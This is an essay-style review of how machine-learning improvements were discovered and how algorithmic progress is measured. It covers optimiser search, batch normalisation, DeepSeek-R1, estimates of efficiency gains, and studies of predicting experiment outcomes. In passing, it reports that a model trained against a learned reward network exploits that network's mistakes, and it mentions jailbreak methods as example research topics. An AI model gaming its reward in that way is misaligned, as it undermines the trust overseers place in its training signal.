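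Many programs that did well on the tiny models failed on larger ones, so the team retested the best on tasks ten times larger, and then a hundred times larger. People then simplified the winning program by removing steps that did nothing, such as a hyperbolic cosine whose result was immediately overwritten, and others that could go without any loss of quality. The simplified optimiser keeps a running average of past gradients, which show how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly. It blends this average with the latest gradient, then moves every parameter by the same amount, up or down depending on the sign of the result. It resembles signSGD, which people had designed by hand several years earlier.

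Lion gave clear gains in image recognition. In the team's largest language-model tests, models trained with Lion predicted text no better than those trained with the existing optimiser, but did slightly better on average on other tasks. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimisers, argues that whether a discovery on small tasks carries over to full-scale training depends on how closely those tasks resemble the real one. Choosing the tasks takes judgement, so automated search also relied on some reasoning. Chen and colleagues proposed an explanation for Lion's success only after the search had found it. They suggested that its equal-sized steps add noise that helps a network perform well on new images.

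### Right method, wrong reason

Batch normalisation is hard to classify as a product of either reasoning or trial and error. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy, who introduced it in *Batch Normalization* (2015), started from the theory that rescaling each layer's inputs would stop them from drifting during training. When they added this rescaling to a leading image classifier, it reached the same accuracy in 7% of the training steps.

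Judged by what researchers knew beforehand, batch normalization came from deliberate reasoning. They predicted an improvement, gave a reason for it, and got the improvement. But the reason was probably wrong. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) repeats a complaint by the researchers Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt that nobody had rigorously shown that reducing drift explained the improvement. Santurkar and colleagues, who ran the test with added drift, also reported in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) that the method did not seem to reduce drift, and that several other ways of rescaling the values worked about as well, and sometimes better.

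This last finding suggests how a wrong theory could lead to a good method. If many kinds of rescaling help, any argument for rescaling something, sound or not, was likely to lead to an improvement. A successful prediction is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. Ioffe and Szegedy's reasoning still saved them a lot of blind search, because it led them to a part of the design where improvements were easy to find.

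Other researchers could build on the method without knowing why it worked. Kaiming He and colleagues used it in their very deep networks, and its measurable effect on the signals passing through the layers helped them rule out fading signals as the problem. They could do this whether or not the theory about drift was true.

### An old idea that needed better models

Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, is decades old. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, which showed how far a simple version of this method could improve a language model's reasoning. The researchers gave their existing model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, problems in mathematics, coding and logic. They rewarded it for correct final answers and for putting its working in a marked place, but didn't tell it how to reason. Its accuracy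 on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches.

The team expected that examples of human reasoning would limit what the model could discover, so they left them out at this stage. They had also seen that when a second neural network assigns the rewards, the model being trained learns to exploit that network's mistakes, so they checked answers with fixed rules instead. They knew that reasoning models were possible because OpenAI had released one, o1, a few months earlier. OpenAI had published few details of its method, but knowing that a goal can be reached makes pursuing it a much safer use of compute.

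Such a simple approach needs a capable model to start from because the model learns from its own answers. It writes sixteen answers to each question, and the training program makes those with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If all sixteen are wrong, there is no better answer to learn from. A model that solves a problem 15.6% of the time has about a 93% chance of getting at least one of sixteen attempts right. For a model that solves it once in a thousand attempts, the chance is less than 2%, so nearly all the compute used on that problem is wasted.

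This fits Epoch AI's suggestion that such training would have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2. Reasoning about the training rule would not have produced DeepSeek's result before somebody had paid to train a strong enough model, although easier problems would have helped a weaker model get started.

### What the papers leave out

People remember these ten techniques because they worked, so they can show how researchers found successful ideas but not how many equally well-argued ideas failed. Even for the successes, Barnett warns that adding up the experiments in a paper gives only a lower bound on the compute its authors used, because papers usually omit failed attempts and early exploration. The total also excludes the earlier research the paper built on and any later tests at larger scale. On the other hand, researchers may have used more compute than they needed.

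Authors also present their work in a logical order, which may not be the order in which they did it. Dao and colleagues may have proved some of their theorems after the program was already running. Only occasional remarks, such as the footnote about countless transformer variants, show the less orderly side of the work. Yang and colleagues admit that only after finishing their largest experiment did they discover that their comparison model used the wrong kind of attention.

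Most of these omissions make research look more reasoned than it was, but one makes it look less reasoned. When a researcher thinks about an idea for an afternoon and sees that it can't work, there is no experiment to report and usually no record. Good judgement may save a laboratory a lot of compute this way, and a history based on published papers would leave out nearly all of these savings.

### Where reasoning was enough

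Reasoning settled the most when researchers could describe their subject exactly. Dao and colleagues knew the sizes and speeds of a chip's memories, and Rafailov and colleagues were rearranging an equation. Reasoning was less reliable about what happens inside a network as it learns. Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation failed, He and colleagues fixed a problem without finding its cause, and Shazeer didn't offer an explanation. *Tensor Programs V* is the main exception, and it drew on several earlier papers of difficult mathematics about very wide networks.

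Even with the best reasoning, researchers usually had to find some numbers by experiment, such as how many attention heads to use or which learning rate to transfer. The searches also depended on what people already knew. Chen and colleagues found nothing useful in two million random programs, and their search succeeded only when they started it from an optimiser that people had spent years developing.

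More thinking would therefore have helped some of these discoveries much more than others. The chips and both programming tricks behind FlashAttention existed before 2022, so a larger or more perceptive group of researchers could plausibly have found it earlier with little extra compute. The same is probably true of DPO, since its starting formula was already known. More researchers could have spotted the flaw in Kaplan's method sooner, but they would still have had to train many models to find the right balance between model size and the amount of training text. DeepSeek's method depended on a strong base model, which required a large training run.

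## Which improvements produced the measured gains

Researchers have tried to measure how quickly algorithmic improvements reduce the FLOP required, and more recently to divide the total reduction among individual improvements. The transformer may have reduced it by a factor of several hundred, while FlashAttention did not reduce it at all, since it does slightly more arithmetic than the method it replaced.

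### Estimating the rate

A widely quoted estimate, about 3x a year, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with each model's error on standard samples of Wikipedia and newspaper text. They started from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for the error of a model with N parameters and D training tokens, and added the calendar year Y:

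effective N = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀))

The formula adjusts D similarly, so a later model counts as if it had more parameters and more text than it has, by a factor that grows at a constant rate g. Fitting the formula to the data showed that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

Between 2014 and 2023 this rate compounds to about 22,000x, while physical training compute grew about a millionfold. Ho and colleagues warned that they had not directly observed a gain as large as 10,000x in their data. They also could not separate gains from better algorithms from gains from better training text.

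Anson Ho, the paper's first author, later surveyed the newer estimates for Epoch AI. Their central values range from 3x to 20x a year, and some have error bars that reach into the hundreds. His best guess is 10x a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x. His estimate covers all of training, including the reinforcement learning that now follows the main run, which the 2024 estimate left out.

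Some of the spread in estimates comes from a lack of data. A simple way to estimate the rate is to pick a level of capability and measure how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls, but often only a handful of models can be compared. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models alone implies a gain of 5¹², or about 240 million times, per year.

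Ho's 2024 formula assumes that all laboratories in a given year are equally good at algorithms, which is false. If the laboratories with the most data also have better or worse methods than the rest, the estimated effect of data will include some of the effect of methods, or the reverse. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, compared the fitted benefit of extra data with results from experiments that hold the algorithm fixed. He tentatively concluded that the 2024 estimate could overstate the rate of progress about ninefold, in which case compute requirements would halve every six years or so instead of every eight months.

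Ho still thinks that efficiency could plausibly have grown severalfold a year, partly because different methods give similar estimates. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. He estimates a gain of 2x to 5x a year from comparisons like this. But he finds the higher estimates hard to reconcile with the changes in model design. At 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two designs are fairly similar.

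### Taking the improvements out again

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the missing factor by experiment. They built a small modern transformer, removed its improvements, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error, a method called ablation.

Each improvement raised efficiency by a factor of less than 4, and most raised it very little. The largest gains, of around 2x, came from Adam, the optimiser behind AdamW, and from a better way of rescaling the values that pass between layers. The team also built a "retro" transformer without four newer features, namely SwiGLU, the better rescaling, the current way of representing word order, and the current schedule for lowering the learning rate. The retro model was 4.7 times as efficient as an LSTM and the modern one 6.3 times, so the four changes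 together gained only about 1.3x.

Reverting one component at a time hurt performance more than that total suggests. As *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out, the components in each package seem to work better together. Multiplying the separately measured gains would therefore overstate the total.

Gundlach and colleagues used published estimates for the improvements they did not test. They put mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, at about 2x, and all the untested improvements together at less than 10x. The total for small models from all improvements, including those they tested, was less than 100x, compared with the 22,000x that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated.

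### One invention whose value keeps growing

Most of the rest may come from improvements whose value grows with compute. Sorting a list shows how this can happen. A naive method that compares every pair of items takes about n² steps to sort n items, while a good one takes about n × log₂ n. The same good method is therefore about three times as fast as the naive one for ten items and about 50,000 times as fast for a million.

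Gundlach and colleagues found something similar when they trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP the modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM. At about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP it was 26 times as efficient. For each design they fitted a curve of the form

error = 1.9 + A × C^(−a)

where C is training compute and 1.9 is the error that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent a sets how quickly extra compute reduces the rest. It was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM. The later changes to the transformer barely affected the slope, but the switch from the LSTM made it much steeper.

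To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The transformer's multiplier is the ratio of the LSTM's compute to its own, so it grows as C^0.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute makes the multiplier about 2.4 times as large.

Suppose a laboratory switches to transformers in 2018, when they give a 30x gain, and then invents nothing. It only increases its training compute tenfold every two years.

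| Year | Training compute (2018 = 1) | Multiplier over an LSTM | Multiplier over the 2018 transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 | 30x | 1x |
| 2020 | 10 | 72x | 1x |
| 2022 | 100 | 173x | 1x |
| 2024 | 1,000 | 415x | 1x |

An analyst who compares each model with an LSTM will see the multiplier grow almost fourteenfold in six years, or about 1.55x a year, and may conclude that the laboratory keeps making discoveries. The same models show no algorithmic progress when compared with the 2018 transformer. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example, in which one series of transformers improves by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs and by 0% when measured against an ordinary transformer.

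It is less clear how far this misled Ho and colleagues. Their formula assumes that algorithms improve with time at any scale, but as one commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* observed, their data include transformers of many sizes from many years. In principle they could have noticed that later transformers were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, but the largest models also tend to be the latest, which makes the effects of scale and time hard to separate.

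With Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues corrected Kaplan's rule for balancing model size against training text, and this correction also saves more compute at larger scales. According to a formula Gundlach and colleagues derived, the two rules are about equally good at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but the correction cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 1.8 at 10²¹, 3.4 at 10²² and 7.3 at 10²³.

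### How far the curves can stretch

The large totals come from extending these curves to the size of real training runs. For 10²³ FLOP, roughly the 2025 frontier on the trend line the team used, the first version of the paper gave a gain of more than 20,000x over an LSTM. It gave a lower total for 2023, the last year Ho and colleagues covered. In November 2026 the team published a revision that halved the 2023 total.

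| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over an LSTM at about 10¹⁵ FLOP | 6.3x | 7.9x |
| Gain at a lower error | 26x | 29x |
| Total gain at 2023 compute | 6,930x | 3,360x |
| Part due to the transformer and the Chinchilla correction | 2,700x | about 1,300x |
| Factor still missing from Ho and colleagues' 22,000x | 3.2 | 6.5 |

In the revised version, the switch to the transformer accounts for 352x and the Chinchilla correction for 3.7x. Everything else the team counted comes to only about 2.6x in both versions.

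The totals are fragile because they require extending the curves to 10²³ FLOP, at least five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. The largest LSTM used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and the largest transformer about 10¹⁸. The team tested how the 2023 total would change if the gap between the two exponents were 25% wider or narrower. It ranged from 485x to 35,860x when the curves were held to the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and from 17x to 2.16 million x when the curves could also move away from those results.

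The LSTM may also have been at an unfair disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and almost nobody has done the same for LSTMs. Training settings matter a great deal. For example, dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, was standard for LSTMs, but turning it off reduced one model's error from 6.5 to 5.9. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the slopes. Tests on much larger LSTMs would help to settle this, but according to Ho the project was short of compute. The final experiments ran for three days on eight chips that were already several years old.

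The evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is much stronger than the evidence for any of the totals. The pattern appears within the measured range, and earlier studies of LSTMs had also found it. If it holds at the frontier, a large part of measured software progress required more training compute, which matters for whether software could keep improving on a fixed stock of chips.

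### Better data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) argues that the missing gains came mostly from better training data. He compares Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, with Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. He considers their architecture and training setup practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, chosen to teach the skills that benchmarks measure. Millidge compares this to the Flynn effect, the long rise in human IQ scores, and to parents drilling a child for an exam from birth.

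Millidge also points to spending. Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that sell human-labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it, as far as he could tell, from large AI laboratories. He offers all this as the impression of someone who works in the field, and calls it "theoretically just vibes". He suggests testing it by training an old and a new model design on both old and new data with the same compute.

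Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each of seven years, from GPT-2's recipe and data in 2019 to the OLMo-2 recipe and the UltraFineWeb collection in 2025. They trained small models on the combinations of recipe and data and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

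Together, the two gains came to 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12.0x and 3.7x would give 44x. Adding the new recipe to the new data saved much less compute than the recipe did alone. Patel and Han describe data and recipes as mostly independent because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores, but that does not mean that the compute savings multiply.

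The result also depends on what the benchmarks test. Models trained on The Pile, a collection that includes research papers, patents and legal opinions, scored worse than models trained on the much simpler web text behind GPT-2. Patel and Han think this is because patents don't help much with everyday multiple-choice questions. They also expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, because these have the capacity to learn from mediocre text and need so much text that heavy filtering would mean training on the same pages many times.

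This evidence contradicts Gundlach and colleagues less than it might seem to, because the two groups measured different things. Ho's and Gundlach's teams both used error at predicting text, which better data reduces only slightly if the test text stays the same. Millidge, Patel and Han were interested in benchmark scores, which targeted data can raise a lot. In the comments on *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, a repost of Millidge's essay, one of Gundlach's co-authors warned readers not to assume that data explains whatever their paper left unexplained.

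Ho thinks both explanations are partly right. Models improved in the year before his survey even though training compute did not grow much, and better data explains that more easily than the growing value of an old invention does.

### A breakdown in five parts

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes sorts the gains into five groups. The first is changes to the core learning method, such as new designs and optimisers. He credits the transformer with a very large gain, but guesses that everything in this group since 2018 adds up to less than 10x, or about 30% a year. The second is techniques that let models handle long documents, which he considers important but can't quantify.

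The third is engineering that fits a model to particular chips, including FlashAttention. This work continues because chips keep changing, but its gains are limited because a chip can't run at more than 100% of its capacity. The fourth is better data. The last category consists of changes that Byrnes thinks are not really efficiency gains, such as training on human feedback and training models to reason at length.

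Byrnes uses the third group to question Dario Amodei's guess that algorithmic progress now runs at about 4x a year. Seven years at that rate would multiply to about 16,000x, and Byrnes suspects double counting. Suppose a company's chips are busy 60% of the time, this falls to 40% when the company adds more chips, and its engineers then restore it to 60%. The company could call this a 1.5x algorithmic gain. But an outsider who multiplies that gain by the growth in chips counts the same improvement twice, because the chips are no busier than at the start. Several commenters replied that Amodei was describing the current rate and might well believe that earlier progress was slower.

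Byrnes roughly checked his numbers against nanochat, a small language model by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy. By Karpathy's figures, OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that this could be 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning methods, 2.5x from engineering and 8x from better data. He picked these factors to multiply to the right total, so they show only that his account is possible. Without the hardware factor, they imply a software gain of about 100x in seven years, or 1.9x a year. That is below Ho's 2024 estimate and far below his later guess of 10x.

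One commenter objected that a measure of efficiency should include reasoning training, since it lets a small model do what once took a much larger one. Another listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including the optimiser Muon, which alone may give a 2x gain. A member of Gundlach's team replied that these techniques fell outside the period the team had set out to explain, which ended in mid-2023. Byrnes raised his estimate for core learning methods from 3–5x to 10x.

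The same critic pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two open model families from 2023 on a test of common sense with about a tenth of the compute. DeepMind's paper contains no obvious algorithmic reason for this. Byrnes suspects the data made the difference, since DeepMind had about twenty times as much text from books. The more efficient model was two years older, which is a problem for estimating a rate of progress from release dates.

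Another of the critic's points supported Byrnes. In published accounts of large training runs from 2019 to 2025, chips did 30% to 55% of the arithmetic they could theoretically do, and that share did not rise steadily. Byrnes concluded that engineers were working hard to keep efficiency from falling as clusters grew, and he rewrote that part of his account.

### Earlier fields

Katja Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected records from chess and Go programs, logic solvers, factoring, physics simulations, scheduling and similar optimisation problems, and machine learning. She concluded that the gains from better algorithms had typically been 50 to 100% as large as those from better hardware.

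Chess programs gained around 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and hardware may explain about half of this. Go programs gained about one stone a year over three decades, with about half of that also due to hardware. Progress in most of these fields came in many steps and looked fairly smooth over several years. Grace cautions that people tend to write about the problems that are improving fastest, and that anything easy to measure probably improves faster than the qualities people care about.

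Ho and colleagues describe a later experiment that directly compared progress in logic solvers with progress in hardware. Solvers from 2019 running on computers from 1999 solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s running on computers from 2019.

Algorithms and hardware have improved at similar rates in very different fields, which would be an odd coincidence if the reasons were unrelated. Better hardware may help people find better algorithms, or make known ones worth using. Grace quotes an email from Yann LeCun about the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which Geoffrey Hinton's team got an error rate of about 15% when everyone else was getting 25%. The team used a type of neural network that LeCun had developed decades earlier. By LeCun's account, a very efficient program for graphics chips let them train a model in about a week on one machine, and they spent eight months trying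 tricks to improve it. In an accounting like Ho's, much of that gain would count as algorithmic, although the team could not have tried so many tricks without the chips.

### Large gains, small gains and their origins

Of the two improvements that account for most of Gundlach's totals, the transformer came largely from an argument and the Chinchilla correction came from measurement. The transformer's inventors had an argument for only part of its eventual gain. They did not predict that its advantage over the LSTM would grow with compute, which other researchers learned later by training larger models.

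The many small improvements are just as hard to interpret. Several of them mainly stop large training runs from failing, a benefit that a count of FLOP at small scale misses, so their combined gain of 2.6x understates their value. Patel and Han think that most model research was valuable mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable at all. If so, developers needed some of the small improvements to get the growing gains from the transformer.

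Data filtering looks the most like trial and error. Developers of recent datasets train a program to predict which pages will improve a model, then test its predictions by training models on the pages it selects. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, told Patel and Han that automated researchers could probably find many improvements of this kind just by testing them. But someone had to guess that educational pages were worth selecting, and none of these breakdowns includes the failed guesses.

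## How well results can be predicted before the experiment is run

If researchers find improvements mainly by reasoning, they should be able to say in advance which ideas will work. Since 2025, several teams have tested this by asking people and AI models to predict results, then comparing the predictions with what happened.

### Choosing the better of two ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its safety rules. They summarized each method without giving its results. The task was to predict which method had done better on more of the paper's benchmarks.

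They gave 45 pairs to 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics. About two thirds of the researchers had published on their topic, and they typically spent nine minutes on each pair. The majority vote of the five was right for 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, about the same as chance. With so few pairs, the experts' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%, so the test rules out very accurate prediction, but the experts might still do modestly better than chance.

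The team also picked the best expert on each topic after seeing the scores, and these five together got 60.0%. This is not evidence of skill, because if five people guessed at random on nine pairs each, the best score among them would average about 69%. The experts also did not agree much. Their individual answers matched the majority 75.1% of the time, but in groups of five people guessing at random, individual answers would match the majority almost as often.

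The test may still understate what researchers know. Every method in it had appeared in a paper, so it left out the ideas that an expert would quickly dismiss. The team describes the 45 pairs as a challenging subset. Researchers choosing the next experiment in their own project also know far more about it than a summary could include.

Experts in a neighbouring field did no better. Companies often run A/B tests, showing two versions of a web page to different customers to see which performs better. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), fifteen practitioners with at least two years' experience predicted the winners of 50 such tests. They were right 48.5% of the time overall, and 49.3% of the time when they felt highly confident.

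### Ratings before and after the work

Laboratories rate proposals and then carry them out. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) studied a task closer to this than choosing between two finished methods. It used 43 ideas for new ways of prompting language models, 19 from researchers and 24 from an AI agent, which reviewers had already scored as written proposals. The team recruited 43 experts to carry out one idea each, which took about 103 hours on average. Then 58 reviewers scored the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

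On a ten-point scale, the average overall score of the AI ideas fell from 5.4 to 3.4 after the experiments were run, and that of the human ideas fell from 4.6 to 4.0. The AI ideas had scored clearly higher beforehand, but afterwards the two groups did not differ significantly.

The early scores also barely predicted which ideas within each group would do well. The correlation between overall scores before and after was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas, where 1 would be perfect prediction and 0 none. For effectiveness, the score closest to measuring whether an idea works, the correlations were 0.02 and 0.17. With about twenty ideas per group and reviewers who often disagree, the study could have missed a moderate correlation, but it probably would have detected a strong one.

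The reviewers' comments suggest a reason for the drop. Before the ideas were carried out, many reviewers assumed the method would work and judged how interesting that would be. One admitted that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". Afterwards, nearly all of them discussed the measured performance, and they noticed missing comparisons and high running costs that they had missed in the written ideas. The experts who carried out the ideas changed about three details per project but never the core method, so these changes explain little of the drop.

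Researchers agree to some extent on which ideas look good. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas, and their scores had a correlation of 0.57. In *SciΠvot* (2026), thirteen PhD students and postdocs read the records of unfamiliar projects. When given two plans to choose from, they chose the same one as the senior researcher in 182 of 248 cases. These comparisons don't measure whether the preferred ideas worked, so the agreement may reflect a shared sense of what succeeds or only of what a good proposal sounds like.

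### Improvements that disappear on a second test

Results should be much easier to predict once an idea has succeeded in a published experiment. Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google checked this in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, the 2021 comparison in which SwiGLU held up. They rebuilt dozens of published modifications in one codebase and trained them alongside an ordinary transformer with 223 million parameters, keeping either the parameter count or the amount of arithmetic roughly equal where they could.

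Only 15 of the 51 variants in the main results ended with a lower error at predicting text than the original Transformer, some of them barely. Five of the 15 were gated layers from the same family as SwiGLU, and several others had many more parameters or ran more slowly. The Evolved Transformer, which was designed by an automated search, ended with a slightly higher error than the original. The 15 out of 51 is only a rough hit rate, because some variants, such as those that reuse one layer's parameters throughout the network, aim to save memory rather than to reduce error.

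To check for mistakes, Narang and colleagues wrote to the inventors of twelve techniques, and all six who replied confirmed that the new versions were correct. Because the team had deliberately used the same training settings for every variant, they also checked whether tuning would help one of the failures, the Universal Transformer, which applies a single layer repeatedly. Only two of the 25 configurations they tried did better than the first attempt, and neither matched the ordinary transformer.

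They concluded that improvements often fail to carry over from one codebase or task to another. Many of the changes that did help were small or had been developed in the codebase the team was using. If they are right, an idea's success depends partly on details of the surrounding software, which a researcher could not deduce from a description of the idea.

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 19 modifications, mostly newer ones, in a model with 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the unmodified model three times from different random starts to see how much scores vary by chance. On an average of twelve benchmarks, only two modifications passed a strict test for improvement, while five made the model significantly worse. Three more count as improvements under a looser statistical standard, so the success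 rate was between 11% and 26%. One of the two that passed the strict test failed to train at 3 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues chose the 19 by hand and did not tune the settings for each one, so they may have missed some real improvements.

Poor tuning can also make a useless idea look good. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten alternatives to the AdamW optimiser. Inventors of new optimisers had often claimed that theirs trained a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. The team tuned all eleven optimisers the same way, changing one setting at a time until no change improved the results.

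No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the advantage fell to about 1.1 times. Muon's advantage also shrank, though one of Byrnes's critics had credited it with a possible 2x gain. Many inventors had compared their optimiser with AdamW using a widely copied recipe whose learning rate was far from the best. Correcting that one number made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model, as large a gain as most of the new optimisers were supposed to bring.

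Comparing two optimisers with identical settings can be unfair, because the best settings for one may not suit the other. Weight decay, a setting that shrinks a network's parameters slightly at each step, works best at about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. Stopping early can also mislead, because the ranking of two optimisers sometimes reversed near the end of training.

The fastest optimisers for the smaller models all treated a layer's parameters as a matrix instead of adjusting each number separately. A researcher who understood why this helps could have guessed which group of new optimisers would be fastest, though not by how much.

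### Learning to predict from past results

AI models can learn to predict better than the experts did. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs of methods and let it search for related papers. It picked the better method in 64.4% of the experts' 45 pairs and in 77% of a larger set of 1,585. It was also tested on 33 unpublished ideas, each paired with an existing method, and got 21 right. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

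Without this training, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%, which the team describes as no better than guessing. That may be too harsh, because they counted an answer as correct only if the model gave it with the two ideas in both orders, and random guessing would score 25% under that rule.

The model learned to predict from results rather than from arguments. When the researchers trained it to write out its reasoning before each answer, the gain vanished and accuracy fell to 48%. They suspect that the model's reasoning was too poor to learn from. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also reports that small models trained on past results can match or beat leading models at comparing ideas, but it does not establish how much this would help a laboratory choose which experiments to run.

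The best recent models can make useful predictions without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose 288 changes to programs for eight small machine-learning contests. Half the changes were meant to raise the program's score, and the other half were meant to be plausible but lower it. Five models then predicted the new score from the description and the code.

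Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, predicting the direction of the change correctly 82% of the time and accounting for about half of the variation in results (R² = 0.49). Under a simple statistical model, a laboratory that runs only the top-ranked idea gets √R² of the best idea's advantage over the average idea, or about 70% for Opus 5.5. More reasoning improved the predictions, as R² was 0.35 at the model's lowest reasoning setting.

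The accuracy of Opus 5.5's predictions varied greatly between tasks, from an R² of 0.94 for spotting abusive comments to 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. In the dog-breed contest, one model proposed making the penalty on large parameters ten times stronger, expecting this to hurt the score. Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would get much worse, but it improved substantially.

Real research is harder than this. Models designed some of the ideas to fail, which makes the direction of a result easier to guess than if every idea were meant to help. The starting programs were also mediocre, which left plenty of easy gains. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 88% of its attempts to improve a score, compared with 62% for GPT-6 Astra and 52% for the Chinese model Kimi K3. No run lasted longer than fifteen minutes.

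*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) set a more open-ended task. Six models read seven recent papers, proposed 415 follow-up experiments, and ranked them. The top-ranked experiments were better than a random pick, but Kanke could not show that they were better than the ones the models had written down first. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) found a modest practical benefit. When a language model chose which candidates a research agent should run, the agent's average benchmark score rose from 0.684 to 0.711. It reached 0.729 when the selecting model could also run small pilot experiments, so the pilots provided two fifths of the total gain.

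Even a perfect reasoner would make some errors, because the same experiment can give different results when it is repeated. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. To measure the effect of chance, Jaffe and Sherburn ran 24 of the experiments nine times each. They compared the models with a simple baseline, which guesses that each score will equal the previous one, and with the best accuracy that chance allows. The models have closed about half the gap between the two, and if the trend continues, they will close 90% of it by October 2030.

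The models in that test could see the earlier results from the same project. According to *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Bansal and colleagues, 2026), records of past experiments likewise improve forecasts. Jiaxin Wen's model had learned from thousands of published results. These predictions therefore depend partly on experiments that someone has already run, as forecasts from scaling laws do.

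### Research taste

Predicting results is only one part of research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn define taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. TasteVal measures experiment design and interpretation on eight problems that they chose in advance. A person or model describes each experiment, and the same AI coding agent always writes and runs the program, so coding skill does not affect the comparison. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one chip.

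Jaffe and Sherburn say that a researcher has twice the taste of another if she needs 20 hours to reach a score that takes the other 40. They call this ratio a compute multiplier, referring to experiment compute rather than training compute. They recruited 24 human experts and set the best human attempt at each problem to 1. On this scale, GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03, and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, scored 0.07. Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. On these problems, good judgement therefore saved a very large amount of compute compared with poor judgement.

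Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether extra thinking reduces the number of experiments needed. They made Claude Opus 5.0 keep working between experiments instead of waiting for results. It searched the literature more widely, wrote down numerical predictions, and decided in advance when it would abandon a run. It became about 1.4 times as efficient, but the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain.

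The experts remained better at one thing, which was telling real improvements from luck. The strongest of them first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake luck for progress. Zhao and colleagues trained their baseline three times to guard against this error.

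TasteVal problems come with a quick and reliable score, which most research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the multiplier for Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. They also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for original ideas and found none with a wholly new component. The benchmark therefore measures taste in tuning, combining and adapting known methods, not the ability to invent something as new as the transformer was.

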